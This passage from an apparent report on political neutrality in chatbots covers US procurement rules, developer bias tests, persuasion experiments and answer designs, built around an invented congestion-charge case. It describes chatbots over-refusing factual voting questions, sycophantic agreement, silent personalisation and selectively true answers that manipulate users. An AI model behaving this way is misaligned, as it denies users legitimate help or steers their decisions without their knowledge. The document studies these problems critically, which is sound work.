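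### US rules for government purchases

In the United States, political neutrality is now a condition for selling language models to the federal government. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directing agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

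The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". It also lets vendors comply by being open about such judgements, for example by disclosing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question.

These terms clearly allow an answer from the night-shift workers' perspective if the user asked for it. They also allow a range of views, provided the developer hasn't deliberately biased it. A default recommendation to introduce a congestion charge is harder to judge because the rule depends on intent, which Fisher and colleagues say outsiders can't fully know. If the recommendation resulted from pooled ratings and nobody at the company chose it, the developer may not have built it in intentionally, even if every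 user receives the same political advice.

The order also illustrates their claim that definitions of neutrality are themselves political. It treats DEI as a dogma that distorts answers, while many supporters of DEI would describe it as fairness. A model that followed the order's view would seem neutral to people who share that view but partisan to those supporters.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing contracts where feasible. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance exempts national security systems and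 expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users, and a way for users to send feedback. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt, particularly the parts on questions open to interpretation, and for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance doesn't set a passing score or name a test that every model must take. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised it for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

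The exception for judgements that are "readily accessible" could cover judgements stated in the answer itself or in a document on the developer's website that few users will open. Only a statement in the answer would help an official while she is reading the advice.

In Free Systems, Hall contrasts two ways of using the exception. A chatbot could infer a user's politics from her past conversations and adapt its advice without telling her, or it could let her choose from a menu of political perspectives. He prefers the menu and built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first, then offers perspectives such as libertarian or MAGA. He admits that choosing takes effort, that users may ignore the menu or end up in echo chambers, and that a poorly written persona could become a caricature. He suggests, among other remedies, that companies write the personas together with the political groups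 they represent.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has proposed stricter terms. Its draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, repeated the ban on intentional ideological judgements but dropped the exception for ones that the user prompts or can readily see. Read literally, the draft could have stopped a contractor from building a feature that answers from a free-market or trade-union perspective on request. It would also have barred a system from refusing to answer because of the vendor's discretionary policies, which would have ruled out refusal as a way of staying neutral.

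The agency published a revised version on 17 June 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new version no longer bans such refusals or mentions DEI by name. But the duty of neutrality became stricter. The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, while the June version requires them to ensure compliance. It also lists ways ideological content might get into a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

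Both versions let the government test a model at any time with its own benchmarks. Under the June version, it has to reveal a benchmark only if it uses the result to take action against a contractor. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the test but prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is neutral. A contractor who loses a contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for removing the system, up to a preset limit. When Pullin and colleagues wrote in July, the clause was still a proposal, open for comment until 3 August.

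These rules apply to federal purchases, so they don't bind a city that buys its own chatbot. They may still affect the answers the city's officials get if developers sell the same model to everyone.

### Developers' own rules and tests

Companies had begun setting rules for political answers before the order. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that when Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. Fisher and colleagues report that Anthropic uses its published system prompts to instruct its models to avoid subjective political questions. OpenAI and xAI have also written instructions on political topics. Hall drew on guidance for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok when he built the neutral answers in his prototype.

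These rules call for different kinds of answer. A model that follows Meta's aim should set out a range of views, while one that follows the instruction Fisher and colleagues describe might decline to discuss the congestion charge. Both companies could call their models neutral, but only the first model would give the official something useful.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI sorts its test questions by political side and by how charged they are. Stray and colleagues adapted this approach for their study, but they criticise all three companies' tests for using opaque methods, considering only the divide between US liberals and conservatives, and not defining terms such as "balance" and "bias" rigorously. None of the tests includes ratings from people on opposing sides.

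The budget office's guidance gives paired prompts as an example of a bias test. A tester might ask a chatbot for the best cases for and against a congestion charge, then compare their quality. This can reveal a model that argues well for one side and badly for the other, but it would miss a model that argues both sides well on request and still recommends the full charge to everyone who doesn't name a side. To catch that, the tester would also have to examine the default answer.

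Stray and colleagues provide an outside check on the models' default answers. Llama Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, scored 0.59 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals, despite Meta's stated aim. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap of the five, at 12 points. Neither result proves that the companies' own tests are wrong, because a model can argue both sides equally well when asked and still give default answers that one side likes more. But all five companies have an interest in reporting good scores, so an official choosing a chatbot should give more weight to tests the developers didn't run.

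The official also learns little from a published score about which way a model leans on her subject. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, and list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the people who rated the model's answers. They want separate labels for different countries and languages, since a model that seems moderate in one country may not in another. The official could use such a label to decide which of the chatbot's arguments about the congestion charge to check first, though it wouldn't make the advice more neutral.

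## How each form of answer can manipulate the user

An answer that both political sides approve of can still push the official towards one option without her noticing. Manipulation here means influencing a decision by bypassing the user's own weighing of reasons, which honest persuasion works through. If a chatbot tells her that a full charge would cut more traffic than a charge with rebates, and she changes her mind because traffic matters to her, it has persuaded her. If it gets the same result by hiding how much a full charge would cost poorer drivers, it has manipulated her, because she could not weigh that cost.

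A selection of true statements can manipulate someone as effectively as lies can. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to leave out unwelcome facts.

Every answer leaves something out, so a better test of manipulation than omission is whether the official would object if she saw how the chatbot had chosen and worded its material. She probably wouldn't mind that it left out the number-plate cameras, but she would mind that it left out poorer drivers if her council had promised to protect them. The same answer could therefore manipulate one user and serve another well, which makes manipulation hard to detect from the text alone. Telling her about the selection may not undo its effect, since biased models can sway people who know about the bias.

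### True sentences that mislead

Every sentence in the answers below is true in the invented case. The first answer is a single recommendation:

> I recommend the full charge. It would cut traffic more than either of the other options. It has no rebates to administer, and it would leave more money for public transport. New York's health department found no extra pollution along the main highways from that city's charge.

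Each reason is a good one, but they all support the recommendation. The answer omits that the full charge would burden poorer drivers three times as much as the charge with rebates, that only 30 of the 100 experts put it first, and that New York's health department also found little benefit to air quality. The flat "I recommend" may itself influence the user. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who saw a recommendation demanded less evidence before they said "yes".

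A list can mention every camp and still take a side:

> A charge with rebates would cut traffic and protect the drivers least able to pay. A full charge would cut traffic even more and leave more money for buses. Some residents would rather not pay.

The first two sentences state benefits as facts, while the last one only reports a wish. The answer leaves out the opponents' main reason, that people without a usable bus would pay for trips they can't avoid. It also leaves out the option of charging only outsiders, which a fifth of residents want. The order could also matter if a reader in a hurry stops after the first option.

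The same trick can favour the opposite side, as in "Having no charge would spare people with no usable bus from paying for trips they can't avoid. Some experts would rather charge everyone." The first view is stated as fact, while the second is attributed to "some experts". A tester could check for this by swapping the grammar of the views and seeing whether the list now seems to favour a different one.

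Reported shares leave less room for loaded wording, but somebody has to choose whose views to count and which options to merge. These statements all come from the city's polls of experts, residents and night-shift workers:

| True statement | Option it favours |
|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 experts want a charge | Either kind of charge |
| 24 of the 40 experts who put cutting traffic first want a full charge | Full charge |
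| 55 of the 100 night-shift workers want a charge with rebates | Charge with rebates |
| No charge is the most common first choice among the 100 residents | No charge |

An official who reads only one of these rows gets an accurate number but is still pushed toward one view. Each row names its group, so she can ask about the others, but she has to think of asking. A developer could prevent much of this by choosing the reference groups before seeing any results and reporting the same groups every time.

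With an answer from a perspective, what matters most is who chose the perspective:

> A full charge would be best for a city whose top priority is reducing traffic. It would remove more cars than a charge with rebates, and the extra revenue could pay for more buses.

This is a good answer if the official asked for that perspective. But suppose the chatbot instead guessed it from her earlier questions about delays. Her council has promised to put low-income drivers first, so the answer doesn't apply to her city. The answer's first sentence states the priority, but she could easily read it as a description of any sensible city, including her own.

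### How far chatbots can move people

Manipulation is difficult to measure directly because a change of opinion looks the same whether it came from good reasons or a trick. But experiments can measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions. Three large studies did this with chatbots that argued for one side. The form of answer closest to this is a single recommendation with reasons.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. The chats changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts typically do. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, which is closer to a policy question, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month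 later.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the chatbot's aim. But Vargiu and Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia quotes, warn that such persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are told to be truthful.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values moved opinion less than either.

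A single 200-word message moved people by only about 7 points, so an official who reads only one answer would probably be less affected than one who keeps chatting. After a month, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The extra claims weren't always true. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. Whether the false claims made the model more persuasive is less clear. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

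*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders on ten UK policy positions. The table gives the change in agreement, in points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI systems |
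|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Even after coaching that let them practise against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave about 7p more.

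The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why more claims persuade people, which the experiments can't show. Each claim may persuade people a little, or a longer case may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Either would be honest persuasion if the claims were true. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and they would then be persuaded without weighing the claims themselves.

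Participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A chatbot that gives the official 37 claims in 15 minutes may make her feel well informed without giving her time to check any of them.

Much of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't help an official who had already put her proposal to the council. But these chatbots had instructions to persuade, so an ordinary chatbot that recommends a charge would probably influence her less.

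### Conversations without a recommendation

A smaller experiment, reported in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), included a neutral chatbot. The researchers asked 336 people in the United States, before and after a chat, whether defence spending should fall or rise. Participants answered on an eight-point scale and had to respond at least six times during the chat. The researchers instructed one chatbot to argue for a cut, another to argue for an increase, and a third to ask balanced questions. The first two had to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it, and participants weren't told that their chatbot might take a side.

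| Chatbot | Participants | Average change in rating | Kept the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a cut | 99 | −0.44 | 47% |
| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 | 66% |
| Argued for an increase | 115 | +0.18 | 44% |

People who talked to the chatbot that argued for an increase ended up 0.43 points higher, relative to where they started, than those who talked to the neutral one, a statistically significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, both persuaders moved people relative to the neutral chatbot, but the 0.19-point difference for the one that argued for a cut was not significant (*p* = 0.41). With groups of this size, the true effect could be zero or a drop of about half a point.

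A balanced conversation can apparently change minds too, since a third of the neutral group changed their rating. Some of them might have done so anyway, but it is unclear how many because the study had no group that answered twice without a chat.

Wise and colleagues also report that people often hardened their views when a chatbot argued against their politics, but their figures give this little support. They say that 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for an increase reacted this way, but 32 is also the number whose rating stayed the same. Only seven of the 62, or 11%, lowered their rating, compared with 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for a cut, compared with nine of 35 who talked to the neutral one.

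The researchers meant to test whether framing the same facts in terms of different values is enough to influence people. Their persuaders had instructions to convince as well as to frame, so the experiment can't show whether framing alone was enough. Their worry about hidden framing is still reasonable, because a user may mistake the chatbot's arguments for a clearer statement of her own views. The researchers suggest labelling value claims where they occur, for example as a "security frame" or an "equity frame", and listing at the end of the conversation which frames the chatbot emphasised. In the misleading list of views, such labels would show that "protect the drivers least able to pay" is an appeal to fairness, but they wouldn't restore the opponents' missing reason.

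Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, tested a chatbot that came closer to offering a range of views under the user's control. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people in Germany used it to compare parties and topics of their choice. It also asked for their opinions on a series of policy statements and explained how well their answers matched each party's platform. The researchers found that the chatbot encouraged people to reflect without necessarily changing their opinions. One would hope for this result from a chatbot that doesn't manipulate, but everyone in the study used it, so the results can't show how opinions would have changed without it.

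None of these five studies tested reported shares. An experiment could show each participant one row from the table of true statements about the congestion charge and measure how far participants' preferred options diverged.

### Silent personalisation

In silent personalisation, a chatbot adapts its answer to what it has inferred about the user without telling her. This can affect any form of answer, since the verdict, the wording of a list and the choice of reference group could all vary with her politics. Two colleagues could ask the same question about the charge, receive different advice and each assume the other had read the same answer.

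Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT does this. They created two personas with typical Republican or Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, but never named a party. ChatGPT received these views through its memory of earlier chats or custom instructions, a text box where users can describe themselves. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat, and compared the answers with those from an account with no persona.

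The answer for the Republican persona with custom instructions recommended church programmes, less regulation and secure borders as ways to improve the world. The answer for its Democratic counterpart recommended education for all, action on climate change and human rights.

A subtler difference appeared in the answers about whether Americans should have to register to vote. All the answers supported registration, but the ones for the Republican persona left out the problems with the current system that the other answers mentioned. A user who compared only the conclusions would have missed the omission.

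The evidence is weaker than it appears from these examples. For most questions, the researchers collected only one answer per persona and method, and ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts. They also measured word overlap, the share of distinct words in either answer that appear in both. The Republican persona's answers from memory and from custom instructions had an average overlap of 0.23 with each other. Each set overlapped slightly more with the Democratic persona's answers, at 0.24 or 0.25.

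ChatGPT stored the Republican persona's views on diversity programmes and vaccination only after the researchers told it to remember them, so the personalisation wasn't entirely silent. The researchers also didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

A chatbot can also infer a user's opinion from how she words a question and then agree with it, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that OpenAI soon withdrew the update. According to Hall in Free Systems, the company said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users want.

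Hall argues that such guesses are especially unreliable in politics, because people who ask political questions may be undecided, angry or testing the chatbot's limits. If the official asks why the city wants to punish people for driving to work, she may believe that it does, or she may be preparing to face a hall full of people who believe it. A chatbot that wrongly assumes she agrees with them will give her a speech for the wrong side, and even a correct guess may leave her without the other side's case. Hall also cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though they end up less informed by using them.

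In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about the person they were talking to, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it, added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average. No method of personalisation added as much as one point. But those models used the information to argue for a position that the researchers had fixed in advance, whereas silent personalisation can change the position itself to suit the user. Her opinion might then not move at all, and a study that compared opinions before and after would record no effect, even though the chatbot had kept her from hearing a reason to change her mind.

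Karadal and Keküllüoğlu recommend that chatbots not personalise answers to requests for information, and that companies leave memory off until a user turns it on. Until companies make these changes, an official could ask her question again with memory and custom instructions turned off. If the recommendation changes, personalisation may have influenced the first answer, but she should ask several times because some variation is random.

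### A visible menu of viewpoints

Hall's alternative is to let users choose a political viewpoint openly. He sketches three designs:

| Design | What the user sees | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation in the conversation | An ordinary answer, then an offer of deeper analysis from a named political viewpoint | Users may rarely accept the offer |
| Several viewpoints at once | Answers from different viewpoints, side by side | Users have more to read, and someone has to choose the viewpoints |
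| Persona marketplace | A menu of viewpoints before any political conversation begins | Users have to choose in advance, may forget what they chose, and may end up in an echo chamber |

The invitation requires the least effort from the official, but if she ignores it she gets only the default answer, with whatever slant that has. Side-by-side answers protect best against hearing only one side, but they bring back the problems of a list, such as which views to include and how strongly to word them. The marketplace makes the choice most explicit at first. But if she picks a viewpoint in January and has forgotten it by June, it works much like silent personalisation, unless every answer is labelled with that viewpoint.

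Hall describes his prototype as rough, and he hasn't reported a test of whether people use it or learn more from it. His consulting clients include the investment firm a16z crypto and Meta, which would have to decide whether to add such a menu to its own chatbots, so independent tests would be more convincing than his own.

The main practical objection to menus is that they take effort to use. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, only 39% of participants responded to all ten policy statements, even though they were paid to take part. People with a quick question may be even less patient. Silent personalisation requires no effort from them, and it can save time when the chatbot's guess is harmless, such as that a city official wants to know about city powers. Hall suggests that companies measure how much less people use a chatbot when they have to choose a viewpoint, and whether they end up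 better informed.

Menus may also entrench people's existing views. Hall quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little of that. Yet a libertarian could pick the libertarian viewpoint every time and never hear another. The chatbot wouldn't be deceiving him, since he would know whose perspective he was reading, but he might trust the answers more because he had chosen the viewpoint himself.

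Whoever chooses the list of perspectives also has some influence. One reader of Free Systems asked where the prototype's five perspectives had come from and suggested adding others, such as a Green and a social democrat. For a congestion charge, even a complete set of political labels might not help much, because night-shift workers and delivery drivers don't all belong to one party. The same reader suggested letting people describe their outlook in their own words. That would suit the official better, because she could type "a council that has promised to put low-income drivers first" and get an answer from that perspective.

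The chatbot could reduce the risk of entrenchment by adding a sentence on who would object most strongly to that answer, and why. The user would still get the perspective she asked for, and the extra sentence would take her a few seconds to read.

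## Conditional recommendations and mixed forms

With a menu of viewpoints, the official has to choose a political outlook before she gets any advice. A conditional recommendation gives the best option for each set of priorities, so she can apply her own without picking a party or a school of thought. The chatbot takes a position on the facts and how they affect the choice, but it doesn't decide how much poorer drivers' losses should count.

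For the congestion charge, the scores used earlier gave two cut-offs for *w*, the weight on relieving congestion. A charge with rebates beats no charge above 2/9, and the full charge beats rebates above 4/7. Few officials think in ninths, but a chatbot can express the same cut-offs as comparisons:

> If sparing poorer drivers matters to you more than three and a half times as much as relieving traffic, the recommendation is no charge. If relieving traffic matters to you over a third more than sparing poorer drivers, the recommendation is the full charge. Otherwise, it is the charge with rebates. This assumes that the full charge scores 10 for traffic relief and 6 for the burden on poorer drivers, and that the charge with rebates scores 7 and 2.

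This is still a recommendation, because anyone who accepts the four scores and knows her priorities ends up with one option. It is also easier to dispute than a verdict without scores, since a critic can point to the score she thinks is wrong.

### Unknown weights, extra values and disputed forecasts

The official may not know her own weights. Even if she does, "three and a half times as much" means little until she knows what one point of traffic relief is. The chatbot could instead ask her whether 7 points of traffic relief are worth 2 points of burden on poorer drivers and, if so, whether 3 more points of relief are worth 4 more points of burden. Her answers determine an option without her having to specify *w*. In a real city, the questions should be about minutes saved and money paid.

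A rough idea of her weight may be enough. Suppose she can say only that *w* lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Compared with the best option for her true weight, she would lose at most 0.55 points by choosing rebates but could lose 0.85 by choosing the full charge. Rebates are therefore the safer choice, and the chatbot can say so without pressing her for an exact weight.

A long list of values is harder to deal with. Suppose running costs also matter, and the full charge costs 1 point to run while the charge with rebates costs 3. An official who gave equal weight to traffic and poorer drivers, and ignored running costs, would choose rebates by 2.5 points to 2. If she gave all three values equal weight, she would choose the full charge by 1 point to 0.67. A conditional recommendation that mentions only two values gives every other value a weight of zero, and she may not notice. But adding every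 value would make the advice unreadable, since five options already make ten pairs to compare. A reasonable compromise is to include the values that could change which option is best and list the ones left out.

The scores may also be in dispute. Suppose a second traffic model predicts that each kind of charge would relieve only half as much congestion. The cut-offs then move:

| Forecast | No charge is best | Rebates are best | Full charge is best |
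|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *w* below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.57 | above 0.57 |
| Half the traffic relief | *w* below 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.73 | above 0.73 |

An official with *w* = 0.6 should choose the full charge under one forecast and rebates under the other, so she has reason to find out which model is better. But the three kinds of user in the earlier example, with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, would each make the same choice under both forecasts. An answer that only reported that traffic experts disagree would leave them worried about something that doesn't affect their choice.

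### Brokers and advocates

Human advisers have long argued about how to be useful to politicians without making their decisions for them. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke summarises the expert roles from his book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred option, while an honest broker tries to clarify the options or add to them. American Scientist retells his example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat. The advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant, and the honest broker provides information on all of them.

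Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if it were a scientific finding. A chatbot that recommends the full charge without disclosing how it weighed poorer drivers' losses comes close to this, even if nobody intended it. A conditional recommendation narrows the choice as an advocate would, but only after the official has supplied her priorities.

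The main criticism of the honest broker role is that nobody can fill it. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* contrasts the role with the political scientist Charles Lindblom's case against the non-partisan analyst. Pielke concedes that the role is very difficult for one person, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He thinks committees do it best. A single chatbot has the same problem and has no committee to point out options it missed.

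The best-known committee of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Under its principles (IPCC, 1998, amended several times since), its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although they may deal objectively with the factors that bear on a policy. If its members can't reach consensus on a scientific, technical or socio-economic matter, the report should represent their differing views.

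The usual criticism is that the panel can't keep the two apart. Its "burning embers" diagram used deepening colours to show how serious the risks become as the planet warms. The panel's scientists meant to let governments decide how much warming was dangerous. One US government reviewer thought the panel came too close to telling them with this diagram, while other reviewers thought it understated the danger. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* reports that Pielke accused the panel of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis.

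The rule has survived these complaints. When the IPCC (2026) prepared a review of its principles in March, its bureau proposed 12 priority topics, which included guidance on the use of AI but not policy neutrality. A chatbot should probably state the value judgements in its answers openly, since even a colour scale can contain one.

### Mapping the routes

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) proposes that researchers act as mapmakers and leave politicians to navigate. Researchers would work with the people affected to explore several policy pathways, each a combination of goals and ways to reach them. They would then publish each pathway's likely consequences, uncertainties and value assumptions. After a government chose and carried out a policy, researchers would check the policy's effects and revise the map.

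Their argument exposes a weakness in conditional recommendations. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they hold that people can't settle their goals first and then look for the best means, because learning what the means would do may change the goals. In their hypothetical example, a government that wants to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. This leads to large-scale bioenergy production, which raises food prices and may increase emissions as farmers clear land. The government then has to add food security to its goals, reconsider how much each goal matters, and perhaps revise the 2°C target.

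The official could similarly tell the chatbot that traffic matters most, accept the full charge, and only then learn that it would take a large part of a night-shift nurse's wages. If this changed her priorities, a chatbot that asked for her weights only once would still be applying the old ones. The chatbot should show her the main consequences of each option before she commits to her weights, and make it easy to change them afterwards.

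A map can also show where opponents agree. Edenhofer and Kowarsch point out that people with conflicting values may still support the same course of action in a particular case. In the invented city, supporters and opponents of a charge might both want more night buses, so the official could introduce those first.

The main objections are bias and the effort required. Researchers can't map every pathway, so they have to choose which to include, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They would involve politicians and other interested groups in the choice. Sociologists of science have since argued that the IPCC's maps narrowed the options in practice. Many of its scenarios relied on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon underground, and governments began to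 treat this largely unproven technology as indispensable. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also describe the mapping as an immense and time-consuming effort. A chatbot could draft a map in minutes, but it can't supply missing studies.

### Advocates before a decision-maker

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposes that a president let advisers argue for different options and manage the debate, rather than ask them to be impartial. The president has to make sure that advocates cover the range of interesting options, and correct faults in the process before they distort the decision. The president also has to compensate for differences in advocates' resources, which include staff, expertise, bargaining skill and access to the president.

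These advocates come from different parts of the government and generally believe in what they argue for. George was more doubtful about devil's advocates, who argue against a policy because they have been assigned to. He cites an account of policymaking during the Vietnam War in which officials had "domesticated" their devil's advocates. But *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which reviews three decades of later research, finds that devil's advocates do help counter conformity, although the practice is hard to carry out well.

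In *Multiple Advocacy*, Destler (1972) objected that George had defined the role of the official who manages the debate but said little about how that official would get the power to do it. He also quoted Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. A president may therefore hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake.

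Using chatbots as the advocates removes some of these difficulties. The city official could have a separate chatbot argue for each option, give them all the same documents and word limit, and reject any argument without hurting anyone's feelings. George noted that multiple advocacy is harder to carry out in a crisis, when leaders need it most. Chatbots can at least write the arguments quickly.

But a model told to argue for a full charge is a devil's advocate in George's sense, since it has no stake in the outcome. It may also argue some positions better than others, as the tests of political personas showed. And because models from different companies tend to give the same answers, three AI advocates could all miss an objection that a night-shift worker who wants to keep her journey affordable would be more likely to raise.

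### Choosing the form by question

A chatbot can answer different questions in different forms. Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways of approximating neutrality and give an example decision tree for choosing among those that apply to a single answer. The tree first separates requests for information from requests for an opinion. For information, the next step is to check whether the facts are contested and, if so, whether the user is asking in good faith. For opinions, it is to check whether the user has imposed a viewpoint and, if not, whether the topic has several commonly debated perspectives. Another step is to check whether a balanced overview is feasible. The table follows three questions through the tree.

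| The official's question | Path through the tree | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does London have a congestion charge? | Seeks information; facts not contested | Direct answer |
| Would a charge push traffic into our outer districts? | Seeks information; facts contested; good faith; overview feasible | Range of reasonable views |
| Should we introduce a charge? | Seeks an opinion; no viewpoint imposed; several debated perspectives; overview feasible | Range of reasonable views |

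The last two questions lead to the same form of answer. For the traffic question, the official needs the competing forecasts and the reasons they differ. For the question about introducing a charge, she also needs to know how the choice depends on her priorities. The tree has no branch for a conditional recommendation or for reporting how many people hold each view. If she had asked on behalf of a council that puts low-income drivers first, that priority would count as an imposed viewpoint under the tree, and the answer would need a label stating its bias.

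Misjudging whether a question is settled or contested can do harm. If a chatbot treats a settled fact as contested, it creates unwarranted doubt or withholds something the user needs. When Fisher and colleagues asked models 44 factual questions from official US voting websites, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused or avoided ten of them, presumably because they sounded political. On the human rights statements, DeepSeek R1 gave several views 77% of the time, even more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may do better.

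The opposite error gives the official false confidence. If the chatbot treats the traffic forecast as settled and tells her that no cars will move to the outer districts, she may not budget for extra buses there. If it treats "Should we introduce a charge?" as a factual question, it presents someone else's priorities to her as a finding.

Judging good faith is riskier still. The tree recommends refusing people who ask about contested facts in bad faith, and Fisher and colleagues also accept avoidance. An official preparing for a hostile meeting might ask, "How much longer can the city hide that the charge is just a way to raise money?" A chatbot that judged her by her wording would refuse to help her answer a question she expects to face. It could instead correct the assumption and explain where the money would go, which would be useful whatever her motives.

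Fisher and colleagues present the tree as an illustration and acknowledge that it is rigid and reflects its designers' biases. Even "Is climate change caused by human activity?" could end up on different branches, depending on how someone interprets the tree's question about contested facts. They also describe a more flexible approach, in which developers learn from users which form of answer they prefer. That would handle unusual questions better, but it would be harder to inspect and could favour the majority's preferences.

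A simpler improvement would be to classify each part of a question separately. "Should we introduce a charge?" involves settled facts about other cities, disputed forecasts and a conflict of values. A mixed answer could state the facts directly, give the range of forecasts, and end with a conditional recommendation. Misclassifying one part would then not affect the others.

### One main model and several community models

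*Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced the system mentioned earlier, in which a main model picks the community model that best fits a requested perspective. The same community models, each trained on text from a particular community, can also help produce other forms of answer. For Overton pluralism, they comment on the question and the main model merges their comments into one answer. For distributional pluralism, the system produces a separate answer from each community's comments, then combines the answers using a weight for each community.

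Those weights affect the result. Suppose the city had one model for each of the three priorities in the earlier table of experts, and each model reproduced its group's votes perfectly. Weighting the groups by size (40, 40 and 20) gives the correct shares of 20% for no charge, 50% for rebates and 30% for the full charge. Weighting them equally gives 25%, 47% and 28%, because the smallest group, which wants a scheme that is cheap to run, gets too much weight.

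The design lets a developer add a community without retraining the main model. *Modular Pluralism* argues that a few models with 7 billion parameters each add little to the cost of running one with hundreds of billions. It is harder to find enough text from each community and to represent people who belong to several. A night-shift worker who lives in an outer district may have concerns that are missing from the outputs of both a model of night-shift workers and a model of outer-district residents. The system mainly covered communities defined by perspective or culture, so a city would have to build its own models of bus drivers or shopkeepers.

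Among later proposals, *Labels have Human Values* trains a single model to answer from several sets of values, so there is no pool of models to maintain. Yin and colleagues propose having several models deliberate over the options, which is closer to George's advocates than to a panel of communities.

### Grading a mixed answer

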